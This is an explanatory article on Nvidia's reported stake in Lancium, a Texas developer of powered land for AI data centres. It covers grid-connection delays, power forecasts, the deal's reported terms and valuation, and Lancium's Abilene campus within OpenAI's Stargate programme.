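# Nvidia's investment in Lancium, a developer of power and land for AI data centres

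## Why a chipmaker invests in land and electricity

Nvidia is an American company that designs most of the processors that AI models run on. Other companies manufacture the chips, and others own the buildings that house them. In August 2026 Nvidia bought a stake in Lancium, a Texas company, reportedly for up to $3 billion. Lancium finds land, obtains permission to draw very large amounts of electricity there, and passes the site on to companies that build data centres. The industry calls such a site powered land and a company that assembles one a power developer.

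Nvidia earns almost all of its revenue from data centres, which accounted for $107.6 billion of the $115.8 billion it reported for the quarter that ended in October 2026. Its data-centre chips are useless outside a building that can power and cool them. As The Next Web's *Nvidia has bought into a third land and power company this month* describes, Nvidia can therefore sell only as many chips as powered buildings can hold, however many it can make.

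Large data centres are measured in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt, a billion watts, is enough for about 750,000 US homes (Fortune, 2026). Nvidia's *2026 Annual Review* (2026) reports data-centre revenue of $194 billion for the year to January 2026, and says customers had by then deployed nearly 9 GW of Blackwell, its main chip generation at the time. Dividing the revenue by that capacity gives over $20 billion of sales per gigawatt. The figure is crude, because the revenue includes older chips and some that were not yet running. Even at half that level, one extra gigawatt of data centres would allow sales worth several times the Lancium investment, provided that the site would not have existed otherwise and that its tenant buys Nvidia's chips.

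### From bare land to running chips

In *NVIDIA's US$3 Billion Lancium Investment to Remove Grid Bottlenecks*, the analyst Larner (2026) gives the time each stage takes at a site like Lancium's. The table lists those times alongside the companies that usually do the work and pay for it.

| Stage | Who does it | Who pays at first | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land, permits, grid connection | Power developer, with the utility and grid operator | Power developer | Up to 3 years |
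| Substation | Power developer and its contractors | Power developer | Up to 6 months |
| Shell: the building with its power and cooling, still without computers | Data-centre builder | Builder and its lenders | Up to 1 year |
| Chips, from installation to work at scale | Tenant | Tenant | 1 to 2 years |

These stages take up to six and a half years when done one after another, and more than half of that time can pass before anyone lays a foundation.

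The long first stage is mostly the grid connection, meaning the physical link to the transmission network and the utility's approval to draw a stated amount of power through it. *Understanding Large Load Interconnection*, by the American energy nonprofit RMI, describes the usual procedure. A site that needs more than about 20 megawatts (MW, thousandths of a gigawatt) must connect to the high-voltage network because the local wires that serve homes can't carry that much power. The developer and the local utility file a request that states the location, size, voltage and date. The owner of the transmission lines then carries out three studies. A feasibility study gives a rough cost and schedule. A system impact study simulates how power would flow across the network with the new customer on it, usually at the summer and winter peaks, and identifies what would overload. A facilities study turns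 the necessary upgrades into engineering drawings. The developer often has to commit more money at each round. Construction starts only after the developer has signed an agreement and, in many cases, posted a large deposit.

The developer normally pays for everything that serves only its site, which may include a new substation and a line to reach it. All the customers in the region usually share the cost of upgrades to the wider network, though sometimes the developer has to pay it. RMI also notes that the procedure checks only whether the wires can carry the power. Markets and separate planning processes address whether there are enough power plants to supply it.

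The substation lowers the voltage to a level the building can use. Installing one may take only six months, but most manufacturers take two to four years to deliver a large transformer, according to the trade magazine Electrical Contractor, so a developer has to order one long before it has a place to put it. Builders face similar but shorter waits. Facilities Management Advisor, citing the property broker JLL, reports an average wait of 33 weeks for data-centre equipment and delays of three months or more at over half of the projects under way in 2025.

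The tenant is usually either a hyperscaler, a very large cloud company such as Microsoft or Google, or an AI cloud, a company such as CoreWeave that mainly rents out AI chips. Hyperscalers build many of their own data centres, but many of Nvidia's largest customers lease. Their rent goes back to the companies that supplied the buildings and land. At Lancium's best-known site, in Abilene, Texas, the AI developer OpenAI uses the computers, Oracle operates them, and the company Crusoe constructed the buildings on land that Lancium had prepared. Nvidia earns money when a customer buys its chips, and the customer has little reason to take delivery until the land and buildings are ready.

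### What a figure in gigawatts means

Power is the rate at which energy is used. A 1 GW site would use 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) of energy a year if it ran at full power without pause, but in practice no site does. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from the US government's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimates that data centres use on average about half of the grid capacity they have requested, because operators keep spare equipment and leave room for maintenance. The report adds that this figure is not well documented.

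Only part of a site's power, called the IT load, reaches the computers. The rest goes to cooling and electrical losses. Smith and colleagues put total use in buildings that house AI equipment at about 1.145 times the IT load, so a site that draws 1 GW runs roughly 0.87 GW of computers.

Announcements are also hard to interpret because the same campus can have several sizes at once. Suppose a developer plans for 1 GW, a tenant has signed for 600 MW, the utility has approved 400 MW, and 100 MW is running. A press release could truthfully give any of these numbers, but only the 100 MW can power chips now. The 600 MW is leased capacity, which is power that a tenant has contracted for, whether or not it is on yet. A developer may sign a lease before the utility approves the power, or get approval without having a tenant. Developers also quote a development pipeline, which includes sites that may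 have neither a tenant nor approval.

### Demand for power and the wait for it

Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. Their central forecast for 2030 is 649 TWh, or 11.8%, within a range of 521 to 843 TWh. If data centres use half their connected capacity on average, the central forecast requires about 148 GW of grid connections, or some 17 GW more every year from 2024. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, has a similar forecast. Its *Powering Intelligence 2026* (Wilson, Blanford and colleagues, 2026) counts sites that are operating, under construction or announced, and projects a share of 9% to 17% by 2030.

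The government's long-range outlook is much lower. In *Data center server energy use grows across the commercial building stock* (2026), the Energy Information Administration projects that servers alone will use between 446 and 818 TWh in 2050. Smith and colleagues' breakdown implies about 425 TWh for servers by 2030, close to the agency's low case for two decades later. Part of the gap comes from method, because the Berkeley researchers start from forecast shipments of chips and servers and leave the availability of grid power out of their model. Their 649 TWh is what the equipment would use if all of it could get a power connection.

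Companies typically ask for power within two years, Fortune reports. But JLL's *Data center sector enters hyperdrive as Texas prepares to dethrone Virginia* puts the average wait for a grid connection at four years or longer. Area Development quotes a lower figure from CBRE, a rival broker, of two to four years in the main markets, where a whole development used to take 12 to 18 months. The wait is longest in Northern Virginia, the largest data-centre market in the world, where Electrical Contractor puts the average for a 100 MW connection at seven years.

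These numbers come mostly from brokers and the trade press, so they deserve some caution. *Speed to Power* (Kahrl and Frick, 2026), another Berkeley Lab study, notes that little public information exists on how long large connections take or what they cost. A widely quoted median of five years describes new power plants that came online in 2025, which go through a separate queue. Kahrl and Frick say the utility's studies are generally the slowest part of the connection process. A presentation by the engineering group ESIG puts them at 3 to 24 months, depending on the type of utility. If that range and the brokers' averages are both right, much of a four-year wait must be spent on construction and waiting for equipment, which faster paperwork would not shorten.

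In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission gave six regional grid operators, not including the one in Texas, 60 days to show that their rules let large customers connect quickly and protect other customers from the cost. In *Large Load Reform*, Majkut, Garcia and Gilchrist compared each operator's existing policies with the commission's five criteria and found that the policies plausibly met them in only 6 of 30 cases. They expect reform to be piecemeal and to take years.

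### Why older buildings cannot take the new chips

Nvidia's own designs have made it harder to avoid the queue by using existing data centres, which already have connections. Its chips come in racks, cabinets that hold many processors wired together. According to The Next Web, one rack draws about 250 kilowatts now and will draw 600 kilowatts from 2027. A 100 MW IT load would fill 400 of the present racks but only 167 of the next. The site would draw the same total power, but each cabinet would give off more than twice the heat.

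Until 2024 most Nvidia systems relied on air cooling. Blackwell's largest racks needed liquid cooling, which not every building could supply. Nvidia offers only liquid-cooled versions of Rubin, the generation that went into production in July 2026. An older hall would need pipework and one coolant distribution unit for roughly every one to three megawatts of computers, or every two to five of the 600-kilowatt racks. It would also need heavier power distribution, larger backup supplies and floors that can bear the weight. Owners can refit some buildings, and older chips will go on running in the rest. But fewer buildings can take each new generation, and Nvidia works to a much faster schedule than utilities do.

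### Which input is scarcest

Many people in the industry see power as a constraint on AI data centres. Data Center Frontier's *Project Stalled* argues that there are enough customers and capital, and that the queue for grid connections has become the main reason otherwise viable AI campuses miss their dates. Nvidia similarly describes the output of AI systems as "bounded by energy" in its annual review, though it has an interest in that view because it sells its chips on performance per watt.

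"Power", however, can mean either the country's total supply of electricity or a connection to it at a particular place. Arshad (2026), in *A 'mismatch in timing'*, reports an estimate by the insurance broker Howden that data-centre demand is growing by 19% a year and the grid by 2%. Data centres use about a twentieth of the country's electricity, so growth of 19% adds roughly 0.9% to national consumption in a year. That is a lot, and the percentage will climb as the base grows, but it does not suggest that the country as a whole is running out. Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, argues that America has enough electricity for its data centres but has trouble getting it to them. If that is right, the shortage is of approved connections at particular places, which are what a power developer sells.

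A data centre can do without a grid connection by generating its own power on site. Majkut and colleagues cite a forecast by the research firm SemiAnalysis that developers will build more than 40 GW of data centres with on-site generation, much of it probably gas-fired. Another firm, Halcyon, has counted 28 GW of such gas plants in development, many of which may never be finished. On-site plants limit the value of powered land because a tenant will not pay more for a grid connection than it would cost to do without one.

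Others think chips are the tightest limit. An AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips placed right beside it, and packaging, the manufacturing step that joins the two. eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) describes growing shortages of both. Howell's *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (2026) attributes memory shortages in several industries to demand from AI. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*, Nvidia has reportedly responded by testing versions of a coming chip with less memory or an older type of memory. Smith and colleagues also describe a shortage of dies, the pieces of silicon from which chips are assembled, and assume it in their forecast of electricity use.

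Prices give some support to this view. The Next Web reports that Nvidia's biggest customers have been told to expect price increases of more than 15% on many servers that contain its chips. If a lack of buildings were already holding back orders, prices should be softening. More expensive memory may explain part of the rise. But Nvidia's revenue also doubled in the year to October 2026, so connection queues have not yet stopped it from selling what it can make.

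There is weaker evidence that a lack of finance limits construction as much as a lack of power does. In a survey for the *2026 Data Center Development Report* by Foley, an American law firm, 63% of respondents expected a market correction before 2030, and nearly four in ten called the pace of building unsustainable. These are expectations, and the same report quotes a partner at the firm who predicts that power will be very hard to get for two to three years. Still, Nvidia announced a $500 billion financing plan with six asset managers in August 2026, which suggests that some of its customers cannot easily pay. Even a project with money and a grid connection may not get built. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) lists shortages of skilled labour and equipment, and local opposition, as threats even to projects backed by big technology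 companies.

Much of this disagreement is about timing, since chips can be the limit in 2026 and buildings in 2029. Chip orders run six months to two years ahead, and Nvidia has already committed more than $100 billion to its suppliers to secure them. Sites take longer, so a company that waited for a shortage of buildings before acting would be years too late. On Larner's timings, a developer that began with bare land in August 2026 might hand over a site with power in early 2030. Lancium, founded in 2017, has sites well past the bare-land stage, which is a good reason to buy into it rather than start from scratch.

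## The Lancium investment, as reported and as announced

Lancium is a portfolio company of Blackstone, a New York firm that buys companies with money from pension funds and other large investors and usually sells them some years later. Blackstone invested through two groups of funds, Blackstone Energy Transition Partners and Blackstone Multi-Asset Investing. Lancium needs a lot of capital to prepare its sites. In 2025 it arranged to borrow $600 million, to be used first for its Abilene campus, according to Pulse 2.0's *Lancium*. By the summer of 2026 it was looking for another shareholder.

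### From stake sale to announcement

On 9 July 2026 The Information, an American technology news site, reported that Lancium was in talks with large technology companies to sell a minority stake, and that Nvidia was one of several that had shown interest. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, had spent some time with Lancium's team, but people familiar with the matter told The Information that these discussions were exploratory and never became formal talks. The sale was expected to give Lancium an enterprise value (the value of its shares plus debt, minus cash) of $7 billion to $10 billion.

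On 24 August The Next Web relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI had also explored investing in Lancium or buying it in the previous quarter, probably between April and June. OpenAI already uses the computers at Abilene, so it had an obvious reason to want priority access to Lancium's next sites. It has also been designing a chip with Broadcom, and a developer that OpenAI owned could have set land aside for that chip. It is unclear how far OpenAI got. The Next Web writes that Nvidia invested "instead", which fits the order of events but doesn't establish that Nvidia outbid OpenAI or that the two competed for the same shares.

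The Information reported the terms on 7 August in *Nvidia to Invest Up to $3 Billion in Blackstone-Backed Power Firm*, citing three unnamed people familiar with the deal. Reuters' *Nvidia to invest up to $3 billion in Stargate data center developer* (2026) summarised the report the same day, and neither company immediately answered Reuters' request for comment. Lancium confirmed an investment on 24 August in an announcement that BIC Magazine, an American industrial trade magazine, carried nearly in full. The table compares the two accounts.

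| Subject | Reported on 7 August from unnamed sources | Announced by Lancium on 24 August |
|---|---|---|
| First payment | $2 billion for roughly 20% of Lancium | An investment, with no sum |
| Later payment | $1 billion more, taking the stake to around 30%, once more campuses reach thresholds that include grid hookups | No mention |
| Enterprise value | About $10 billion | No mention |
| Guarantees of construction debt or leases | None | No mention |
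| Share listing | Possible in 2027 | No mention |
| Capacity with a customer | 4 GW | 4 GW |
| Capacity in development | As much as 15 GW, awaiting the right to connect | More than 15 GW |
| Use of the sites | Power for the data centres of Nvidia's customers | "Strategic deployment sites" for Nvidia's systems |

Most of the announcement concerns technology. Only one sentence mentions the investment, saying that Nvidia "has made a strategic investment in Lancium". The tense suggests that Nvidia had signed by then and had probably paid the first instalment. Nico Caprez, the Nvidia vice president whom Lancium quoted, talked about deploying Nvidia's systems but did not mention the stake. Lancium's law firm, Kirkland & Ellis, repeated the sentence about the investment in *Kirkland Advises Lancium on Partnership with NVIDIA*, again without giving a sum. StorageReview notes in *Lancium Adds NVIDIA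 as Investor and Partner, Targeting Gigawatt AI Factories* that the companies also gave no deployment dates for any campus.

A week earlier, Nvidia had announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy, another developer of AI campuses. The Lancium stake is larger if The Information's figures are right, but neither Nvidia nor Lancium has disclosed the amount.

On 3 September Larner still described the share listing as a rumour. By early December 2026 there was no public sign of a filing for a listing or of the further $1 billion. This is weak evidence about Lancium's intentions, because an American company can submit its draft prospectus to the regulator confidentially and publish it only shortly before it starts marketing the shares, and a private company has no general duty to announce that a shareholder has paid an instalment.

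### How far to trust the reported terms

The many reports of the $3 billion figure appear to have one origin. Reuters attributed every term to The Information. Larner states the $2 billion, the 20% and the later $1 billion as fact without naming a source, and the numbers match the August report exactly. The repeated coverage therefore provides no evidence beyond the accounts of three people.

Those people seem to have been close to the deal. The Information named Nvidia as an interested party in July and reported an agreement 17 days before Lancium confirmed one. Since the sources were right about the buyer and the timing, they were probably in a position to know the price too. They may also have had reasons to present it favourably, as "up to $3 billion" does for a price of $2 billion plus a conditional sum. People familiar with a share sale often work for the seller, the buyer or their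 advisers, and a company that may list its shares within a year or so benefits when the press reports a high valuation.

A listing would settle most of this. The prospectus would have to show Lancium's debts, its main shareholders and any important agreements with them.

### What the price implies

If $2 billion bought 20% of Lancium, all its shares were worth $10 billion. Nvidia seems to have bought new shares from the company rather than existing ones from Blackstone, since The Information's sources expected the capital to help Lancium expand. In that case, the existing shareholders' stake was worth $8 billion, and the other $2 billion was Nvidia's cash.

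The reported enterprise value is also about $10 billion, which is odd. Enterprise value adds debt to the value of the shares and subtracts cash, so the two numbers match only when debt and cash are equal. Suppose Lancium owes the full $600 million that it arranged in 2025, and its only cash is Nvidia's first payment. The calculation is then

$10 billion + $0.6 billion − $2 billion = $8.6 billion.

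The result would reach $10 billion only if Lancium had debts of $2 billion, more than three times the amount it has announced. Lancium may have borrowed more without publicity, but a simpler explanation is that nobody subtracted its cash. The Information wrote that the $10 billion "includes the investment and its debt" and did not mention cash. On that reading, the shares would be worth $9.4 billion and the debt $0.6 billion. Nvidia's $2 billion would then have bought 21.3% of the company, which a reporter could fairly call roughly 20%.

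The same reading also helps explain the larger stake. If Nvidia bought a further $1 billion of new shares at an unchanged price, it would have invested $3 billion in a company whose shares were then worth $10.4 billion, giving it a 28.8% stake. If the shares were worth $10 billion before that purchase, the stake would be 27.3%. Either could be rounded to "around 30%", though 28.8% is closer. The strict enterprise value could therefore be nearer $8.6 billion than $10 billion, but the difference is too small to change the comparisons that follow.

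The stake of around 30% also suggests that the companies may have fixed the price of the later shares in advance, or nearly so. Nvidia pays the further $1 billion only after more campuses have reached their thresholds, and by then Lancium should be worth more. If its share price had risen by half, $1 billion would buy fewer shares and Nvidia would end up with only 25%. Under a fixed price, Nvidia would buy at the old price after learning that the sites had succeeded.

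The trigger for the payment is less clear. The Information mentions "grid hookups" among the thresholds, and elsewhere refers to Lancium securing additional planned power. A hookup could mean a signed agreement with the utility or a line that is carrying current, and the two can be years apart. The number of campuses that must qualify is also unknown.

Whatever the exact trigger, the arrangement protects Nvidia better than it protects Lancium. Four days before The Information's report, Texas governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause in new data-centre grid connections until projects had gone through further reviews. The Information described Lancium's pending sites as well placed for approval because the utility, American Electric Power, had already completed the required studies. Larner was more worried, and thought a long pause could leave Lancium with scarce money tied up in grid applications,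 so that Nvidia's investment might cover short-term cash needs instead of expansion. In that situation, Lancium would not receive the further $1 billion when it was short of cash.

### Four, fifteen or nineteen gigawatts

The Information lists four contracts that make up the 4 GW of leased capacity, though they add up to 4.1 GW. At Abilene, Oracle and OpenAI have 1.2 GW, and Crusoe is building a 900 MW data centre for Microsoft. Crusoe is also building 1 GW at Childress. w.media's *Lancium partners with NVIDIA to roll out AI platform across its portfolio* (2026) says the Childress capacity is for a hyperscaler that the companies have not named. The data-centre company QTS recently contracted for the remaining 1 GW in Turkey, a small town in north-west Texas.

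QTS has belonged to Blackstone funds since 2021, so about a quarter of Lancium's leased capacity is a contract between two companies with the same backer. The contract may well be sound, as QTS is a large builder with many customers of its own. But QTS leases its buildings to others, and the power at Turkey won't lead to chip sales until someone signs up to run computers there. A gigawatt leased at Turkey is therefore weaker evidence of demand than one leased at Abilene, where the tenants are known.

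Sources differ on whether the 15 GW in development includes these 4 GW. Kirkland & Ellis's headline refers to a "15+ GW portfolio", which sounds like a total. Lancium's announcement mentions 4 GW of leased capacity "and" a pipeline of more than 15 GW, which could be read either way. StorageReview puts the 4 GW "alongside" the pipeline, and w.media writes of "a further 15 GW". The Information separates the two most explicitly, describing the 15 GW as additional land whose right to connect is still pending, while the 4 GW already has power and customers. The likeliest total is therefore about 19 GW.

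Lancium says the pipeline is at least 15 GW, while The Information reports that it is at most 15 GW. Lancium also calls all of it powered land, although The Information reports that none of it has permission to draw the power yet.

The choice of total has a large effect on the price per gigawatt.

| What counts as Lancium's capacity | Total | Enterprise value per GW, at $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
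| Leased capacity alone | 4 GW | $2.5 billion |
| A 15 GW portfolio that includes the leased capacity | 15 GW | $0.67 billion |
| Leased capacity plus a 15 GW pipeline | 19 GW | $0.53 billion |

None of these figures is a realistic price for any single site. The figure for leased capacity assumes that the pipeline is worthless, and the lower figures assume that land waiting for approval is worth as much as land with power and a tenant. As an illustration, if a gigawatt in the pipeline were worth a fifth as much as a leased one, the leased sites would be worth about $1.4 billion per gigawatt and the pipeline about $0.3 billion. More than $4 billion of the $10 billion would then be for sites that cannot connect until they are approved.

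Even the highest price is small beside the cost of a finished data centre. Reuters' *OpenAI weighs leasing Ohio data center with Nvidia backing, The Information reports* (2026) gives a cost of at least $500 billion for a 10 GW campus at current input prices, or at least $50 billion per gigawatt. Lancium's value per leased gigawatt is about 5% of that, and its value per gigawatt across all 19 GW is about 1%. The comparison is loose, because enterprise value measures what investors expect Lancium to earn from its sites, not what the sites cost to prepare. Still, a company has room to raise its prices when its product is a small part of the total cost and slow to replace, which would be a good reason to own its shares even for an investor that doesn't sell chips.

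### What Nvidia gets, and whether it is exclusive

According to The Information's sources, the deal is purely equity. A listing would make Nvidia's shares in Lancium easier to sell. Nvidia has been willing to consider covering construction loans or a tenant's rent elsewhere, but it has not promised to do so at Lancium's sites, so the most it can lose directly is the money it invests.

The Information reports that the deal is meant to help Nvidia secure "multiple gigawatts of pending power rights" for its customers, but does not explain how. Owning a fifth of Lancium does not entitle Nvidia to a matching share of its power. An investor can negotiate for a board seat, a veto over some decisions, or the right to propose tenants before a site goes to anyone else, and any of these could be worth more to Nvidia than the shares. Neither company has announced that Nvidia has such rights.

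The companies have announced that Lancium's campuses will be places to deploy Nvidia's full range of computing, networking and software. Lancium will also adopt Nvidia's DSX designs, a set of blueprints and tools for AI data centres. The announcement does not promise that the sites will run only Nvidia chips. The closest statement comes from Lancium's chief executive, Michael McNamara, who said that the partnership "ensures that every campus in our portfolio" will have the industry's most advanced technology, which in context plainly means Nvidia's.

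But a campus with nine halls of Nvidia systems and a tenth full of another company's chips would still fit McNamara's description. The announcement does not use "only", "exclusive" or a similar word, and calling a site a "strategic deployment site" for one supplier does not exclude others. A week earlier, Nvidia had announced that SB Energy's campus in Ohio would exclusively host Nvidia's computing, according to The Next Web. The absence of that word from Lancium's announcement is fairly strong evidence that Nvidia did not obtain the same commitment in Texas.

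Lancium may not have been able to give one, since its tenants choose their own computers. The 4 GW already under contract includes Microsoft's building, and Microsoft designs its own AI chips and also buys Nvidia's. Nvidia's investment cannot change what those tenants install unless their existing leases restrict the choice of chips, which would be unusual for a landlord with no stake in a chipmaker's sales.

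Nvidia has more influence over the pipeline, where no one has signed yet. When two possible tenants want the same site, Lancium can prefer the one that buys from Nvidia. It can also ask builders to follow the DSX designs, which specify how much power, cooling and space a given amount of Nvidia computing needs. A hall planned this way is easiest to fill with Nvidia's racks. A tenant that brought enough money could probably overcome Nvidia's advantage. Blackstone and the other shareholders would hold most of Lancium even after the further $1 billion, and they have no reason to turn away a good tenant to help Nvidia's sales.

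### The outlay compared with chip sales

Nvidia's sales per gigawatt are uncertain, but the available figures put them roughly between $20 billion and $50 billion. The lower limit, just over $20 billion, is a crude estimate from Nvidia's annual figures. The upper limit is the total cost of a finished gigawatt, part of which goes to buildings, power equipment and other suppliers. The true figure for the newest systems is probably well above $20 billion. Lancium's announcement also mentions a DSX tool that is supposed to fit up to 40% more Nvidia processors into the same power budget. If a tenant achieved the full 40% and paid the same price per processor, $20 billion in sales would become $28 billion.

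The low figure, $20 billion of sales per gigawatt, is the safer one for judging the investment. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, puts Nvidia's gross margin near 75%, which would leave a gross profit of about $15 billion per gigawatt, before research and other overheads. The whole $3 billion investment equals the gross profit on 0.2 GW. Lancium's pipeline is 15 GW, 75 times that size, and filling all of it with Nvidia systems would bring in at least $300 billion of sales over the years.

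Most of those sales would probably have happened without the investment, so they are not a return on it. Nvidia has roughly 90% of the market for AI processors, according to the same Bloomberg figures. If Lancium's future tenants bought chips in the same proportions as everyone else, Nvidia would supply about 13.5 GW of the pipeline without owning any of Lancium, leaving 1.5 GW to win from competitors. That 1.5 GW is worth $22.5 billion in gross profit, and winning 13% of it would match the $3 billion. Nvidia might have had more to lose if OpenAI had bought Lancium and reserved sites for its own chip, which makes Nvidia's purchase easier to understand as defensive.

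The investment could also pay off by making sites available that otherwise would not exist. This case is less convincing, because several technology companies were interested in Lancium in July and it could probably have raised money from one of them. Nvidia's money may have brought some sites forward, since Lancium can use it to order transformers early, pay deposits and start substations before a tenant commits, though it can't make a utility finish its studies sooner. At a cost of capital of 10% a year, earning $15 billion per gigawatt one year earlier is worth about $1.4 billion per gigawatt to Nvidia, so bringing a little over 2 GW forward by a year would match $3 billion. But that works only if Nvidia has chips to put there. If memory and packaging limit its output that year, a new site in Texas would take chips that would have gone somewhere else.

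All of these comparisons leave out the value of the shares Nvidia holds in return for its $3 billion. If Lancium's approvals stalled and the stake lost half its value, Nvidia would lose $1.5 billion, about its gross profit on 100 MW of computers. If the stake doubled in value, the gain would equal its gross profit on 200 MW. In either case, a modest change in the number of Nvidia systems at Lancium's sites would matter more to Nvidia than the change in the value of its stake.

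## The Abilene campus

More than half of Lancium's leased capacity, about 2.1 GW of 4 GW, is at Abilene, a West Texas city of about 126,000 people. Abilene is also the only large Lancium site where AI chips are already running, so it shows most clearly what the company does for its tenants and how it makes money.

### From Bitcoin to AI

Lancium started in 2017, and its early plans centred on Bitcoin mining, in which computers compete to process payments in a digital currency and earn new coins. Miners need cheap electricity above all, and they lose little by switching off for an hour. West Texas suited them because its wind and solar farms sometimes produce more power than the grid can carry, which lowers the price.

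In December 2021 Abilene and surrounding Taylor County approved a Lancium campus on about 800 acres. The campus was to host Bitcoin mining and other heavy users of electricity, starting at 200 MW with room to pass 1 GW, according to *Taylor County and City of Abilene Announce Historic Partnership with Lancium* (2021) from the Development Corporation of Abilene, the city's business-recruitment body. Lancium and its customers expected to spend $2.4 billion over 20 years and create 57 full-time jobs.

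Bitcoin mines and AI data centres both need land, a substation and permission to draw a lot of power. Lancium already had a 200 MW substation at Abilene when AI companies began looking for sites. In June 2024 the local authorities amended their agreements with Lancium to allow a larger project, as the Development Corporation of Abilene (2024) announced. A month later Crusoe, a former cryptocurrency miner, said it would build a 200 MW data centre there and later expand to 1.2 GW, according to insideHPC's *Crusoe to Build 200MW AI Data Center* (2024). The Development Corporation of Abilene's *TEDC 2025 CEDA Application* (2025) puts the planned investment at more than $47 billion for eight buildings, up from $3.4 billion for two. The site also grew, to 1,100 acres according to a fact sheet from Oracle (2025). Lancium has made the same change on a smaller scale at Fort Stockton, where its 25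 MW campus used to be a Bitcoin mine, according to Larner.

The early start saved Crusoe a long wait. Crusoe began clearing land around the start of June 2024, and the first building was fully operational about 16 months later, three years and nine months after the local approval in 2021.

### Who builds, who pays and who carries the risk

Lancium owns the campus and leases part of it to Crusoe. In March 2025 the Development Corporation of Abilene (2025) reported that Lancium had finished the 200 MW substation and was building a second one with 1 GW of capacity. Together they give the campus its 1.2 GW grid connection.

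Crusoe constructs the buildings in a joint venture with two investment firms, Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure, according to Converge Digest. Sacra, which researches private companies, puts the venture at $15 billion and says J.P. Morgan led a $7.1 billion construction loan for the second phase, the last six buildings. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2024) lists $140 million of work to fit out data halls and an office inside the first building, paid for with private money that did not come from the tenant.

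Oracle rents the buildings, fills them with Nvidia chips that it owns, and sells the computing power to OpenAI. According to Data Center Dynamics, Oracle originally planned to sublease the site to Microsoft, which would have supplied OpenAI.

| Company | What it supplies | Who pays it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancium | Land, grid connection, substations | Crusoe | Spending before a tenant signs; a builder that stops paying |
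| Crusoe and its partners | Buildings with power and cooling | Oracle | Cost overruns, delays and breakdowns |
| Oracle | Chips and their operation | OpenAI | Owning chips that OpenAI no longer wants or can't pay for |
| OpenAI | AI models | Its users and investors | Too little demand for the models |

The contracts are private, so the last column is inferred from who owns what and who owes rent to whom. Lancium seems to have taken its biggest risk early, when it paid for land and a substation with no AI tenant in prospect. It now depends on rent from Crusoe, which in turn depends on rent from Oracle. If OpenAI needed less computing, Oracle would presumably still owe rent, and it would own chips that lose much of their value within a few years. Lancium would still own land with a large grid connection, which another company could use.

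Lancium earns money from its software as well as from rent. According to Larner, Lancium uses the software to buy power when it is cheap and to cut consumption when demand peaks, and the grid operator pays it for those cuts. Lancium also licenses the software to other data-centre operators. It has not published its accounts or the rent at Abilene, so the share of its income from each source is unknown.

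The $600 million loan gives a rough idea of the rent Lancium needs. Santander, a Spanish bank, structured and underwrote it alone, and Pulse 2.0 says the money covers both construction and operation at Abilene, with some flexibility to fund other sites. At an assumed rate of 8%, interest would be $48 million a year, or $40 for every kilowatt of the 1.2 GW connection. If Abilene's rent had to support the whole loan, it would have to exceed that amount before Lancium could repay any of the debt or make a profit. The loan equals 1.3% of the $47 billion planned for the eight buildings, another sign that Lancium's part of the total cost is small.

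### Abilene's place in Stargate

Abilene is the first site of Stargate, the data-centre programme of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. President Trump announced Stargate at the White House in January 2025, with a planned investment of $500 billion. In July 2025 Oracle agreed to develop 4.5 GW of capacity for OpenAI. By September the partners had named five more sites, which brought planned capacity to 7 GW and planned investment to more than $400 billion over three years, according to Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* (2025).

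The research organisation Epoch AI surveyed the programme in *OpenAI Stargate* (April 2026). It counted seven US sites, with more than 9 GW planned by 2029, and only Abilene was running. The others are in Shackelford and Milam counties in Texas, and in New Mexico, Wisconsin, Michigan and Ohio.

Stargate as a whole is weaker evidence for Lancium's business than its flagship Abilene campus suggests. The sites in Shackelford County, Milam County and New Mexico, which account for 5.4 GW, more than half of the programme, plan to generate most or all of their own power. At the Shackelford site, just across the county line from Abilene, the developer Vantage is building 2 GW with its own gas plant. Epoch AI explains this as a way to avoid waiting for a grid connection. OpenAI has therefore been willing to use sites without a large grid connection, even near a campus that has one.

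### What was running by late 2026

Each of the eight buildings has an IT load of 103 MW and room for about 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* uses satellite images, public filings and company statements to date the buildings' start.

| Date | Buildings at work | IT load | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 September 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | Images and a Crusoe announcement |
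| 24 December 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | A state filing and images |
| 23 May 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | Estimate from images and an Oracle post |
| 10 September 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | Oracle's statement to investors |
| 1 November 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | Estimate from the pace of earlier buildings |

The September figure is the best supported, because Oracle told investors that it had delivered six buildings with 618 MW, or 75% of the total, to its customer. Epoch AI takes this to mean that the chips were in place and ready to use. Oracle gave no date for the other two buildings. For its November figure, Epoch AI assumed that Building 8 took as long as Building 3 to get from a similar stage of construction to full operation. The same method gave a slightly early estimate in the spring. Epoch AI estimated in mid-April that four buildings were operating, but a few days later Oracle put the operating capacity at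 200 MW, which matches two buildings. All eight buildings may well be running in December 2026, but Oracle has publicly reported delivering only six.

If the estimate is right, Abilene is the third-largest known AI data centre by IT load. Epoch AI ranks it behind SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis (1,246 MW) and a site Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle (1,037 MW).

The 824 MW and 1.2 GW figures describe the same eight buildings. The 824 MW is the IT load, and the 1.2 GW is the most the whole site might draw at once, or 1.46 times the IT load. The ratio is typically about 1.3 for data centres, according to Epoch AI, but Abilene has hot summers and cools its chips without evaporating water, which takes more electricity. Epoch AI uses a similar ratio, 1.43, for the Shackelford site. The average ratio over a year should be much lower, because cooling demand peaks on only a few afternoons.

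### Grid power and gas turbines

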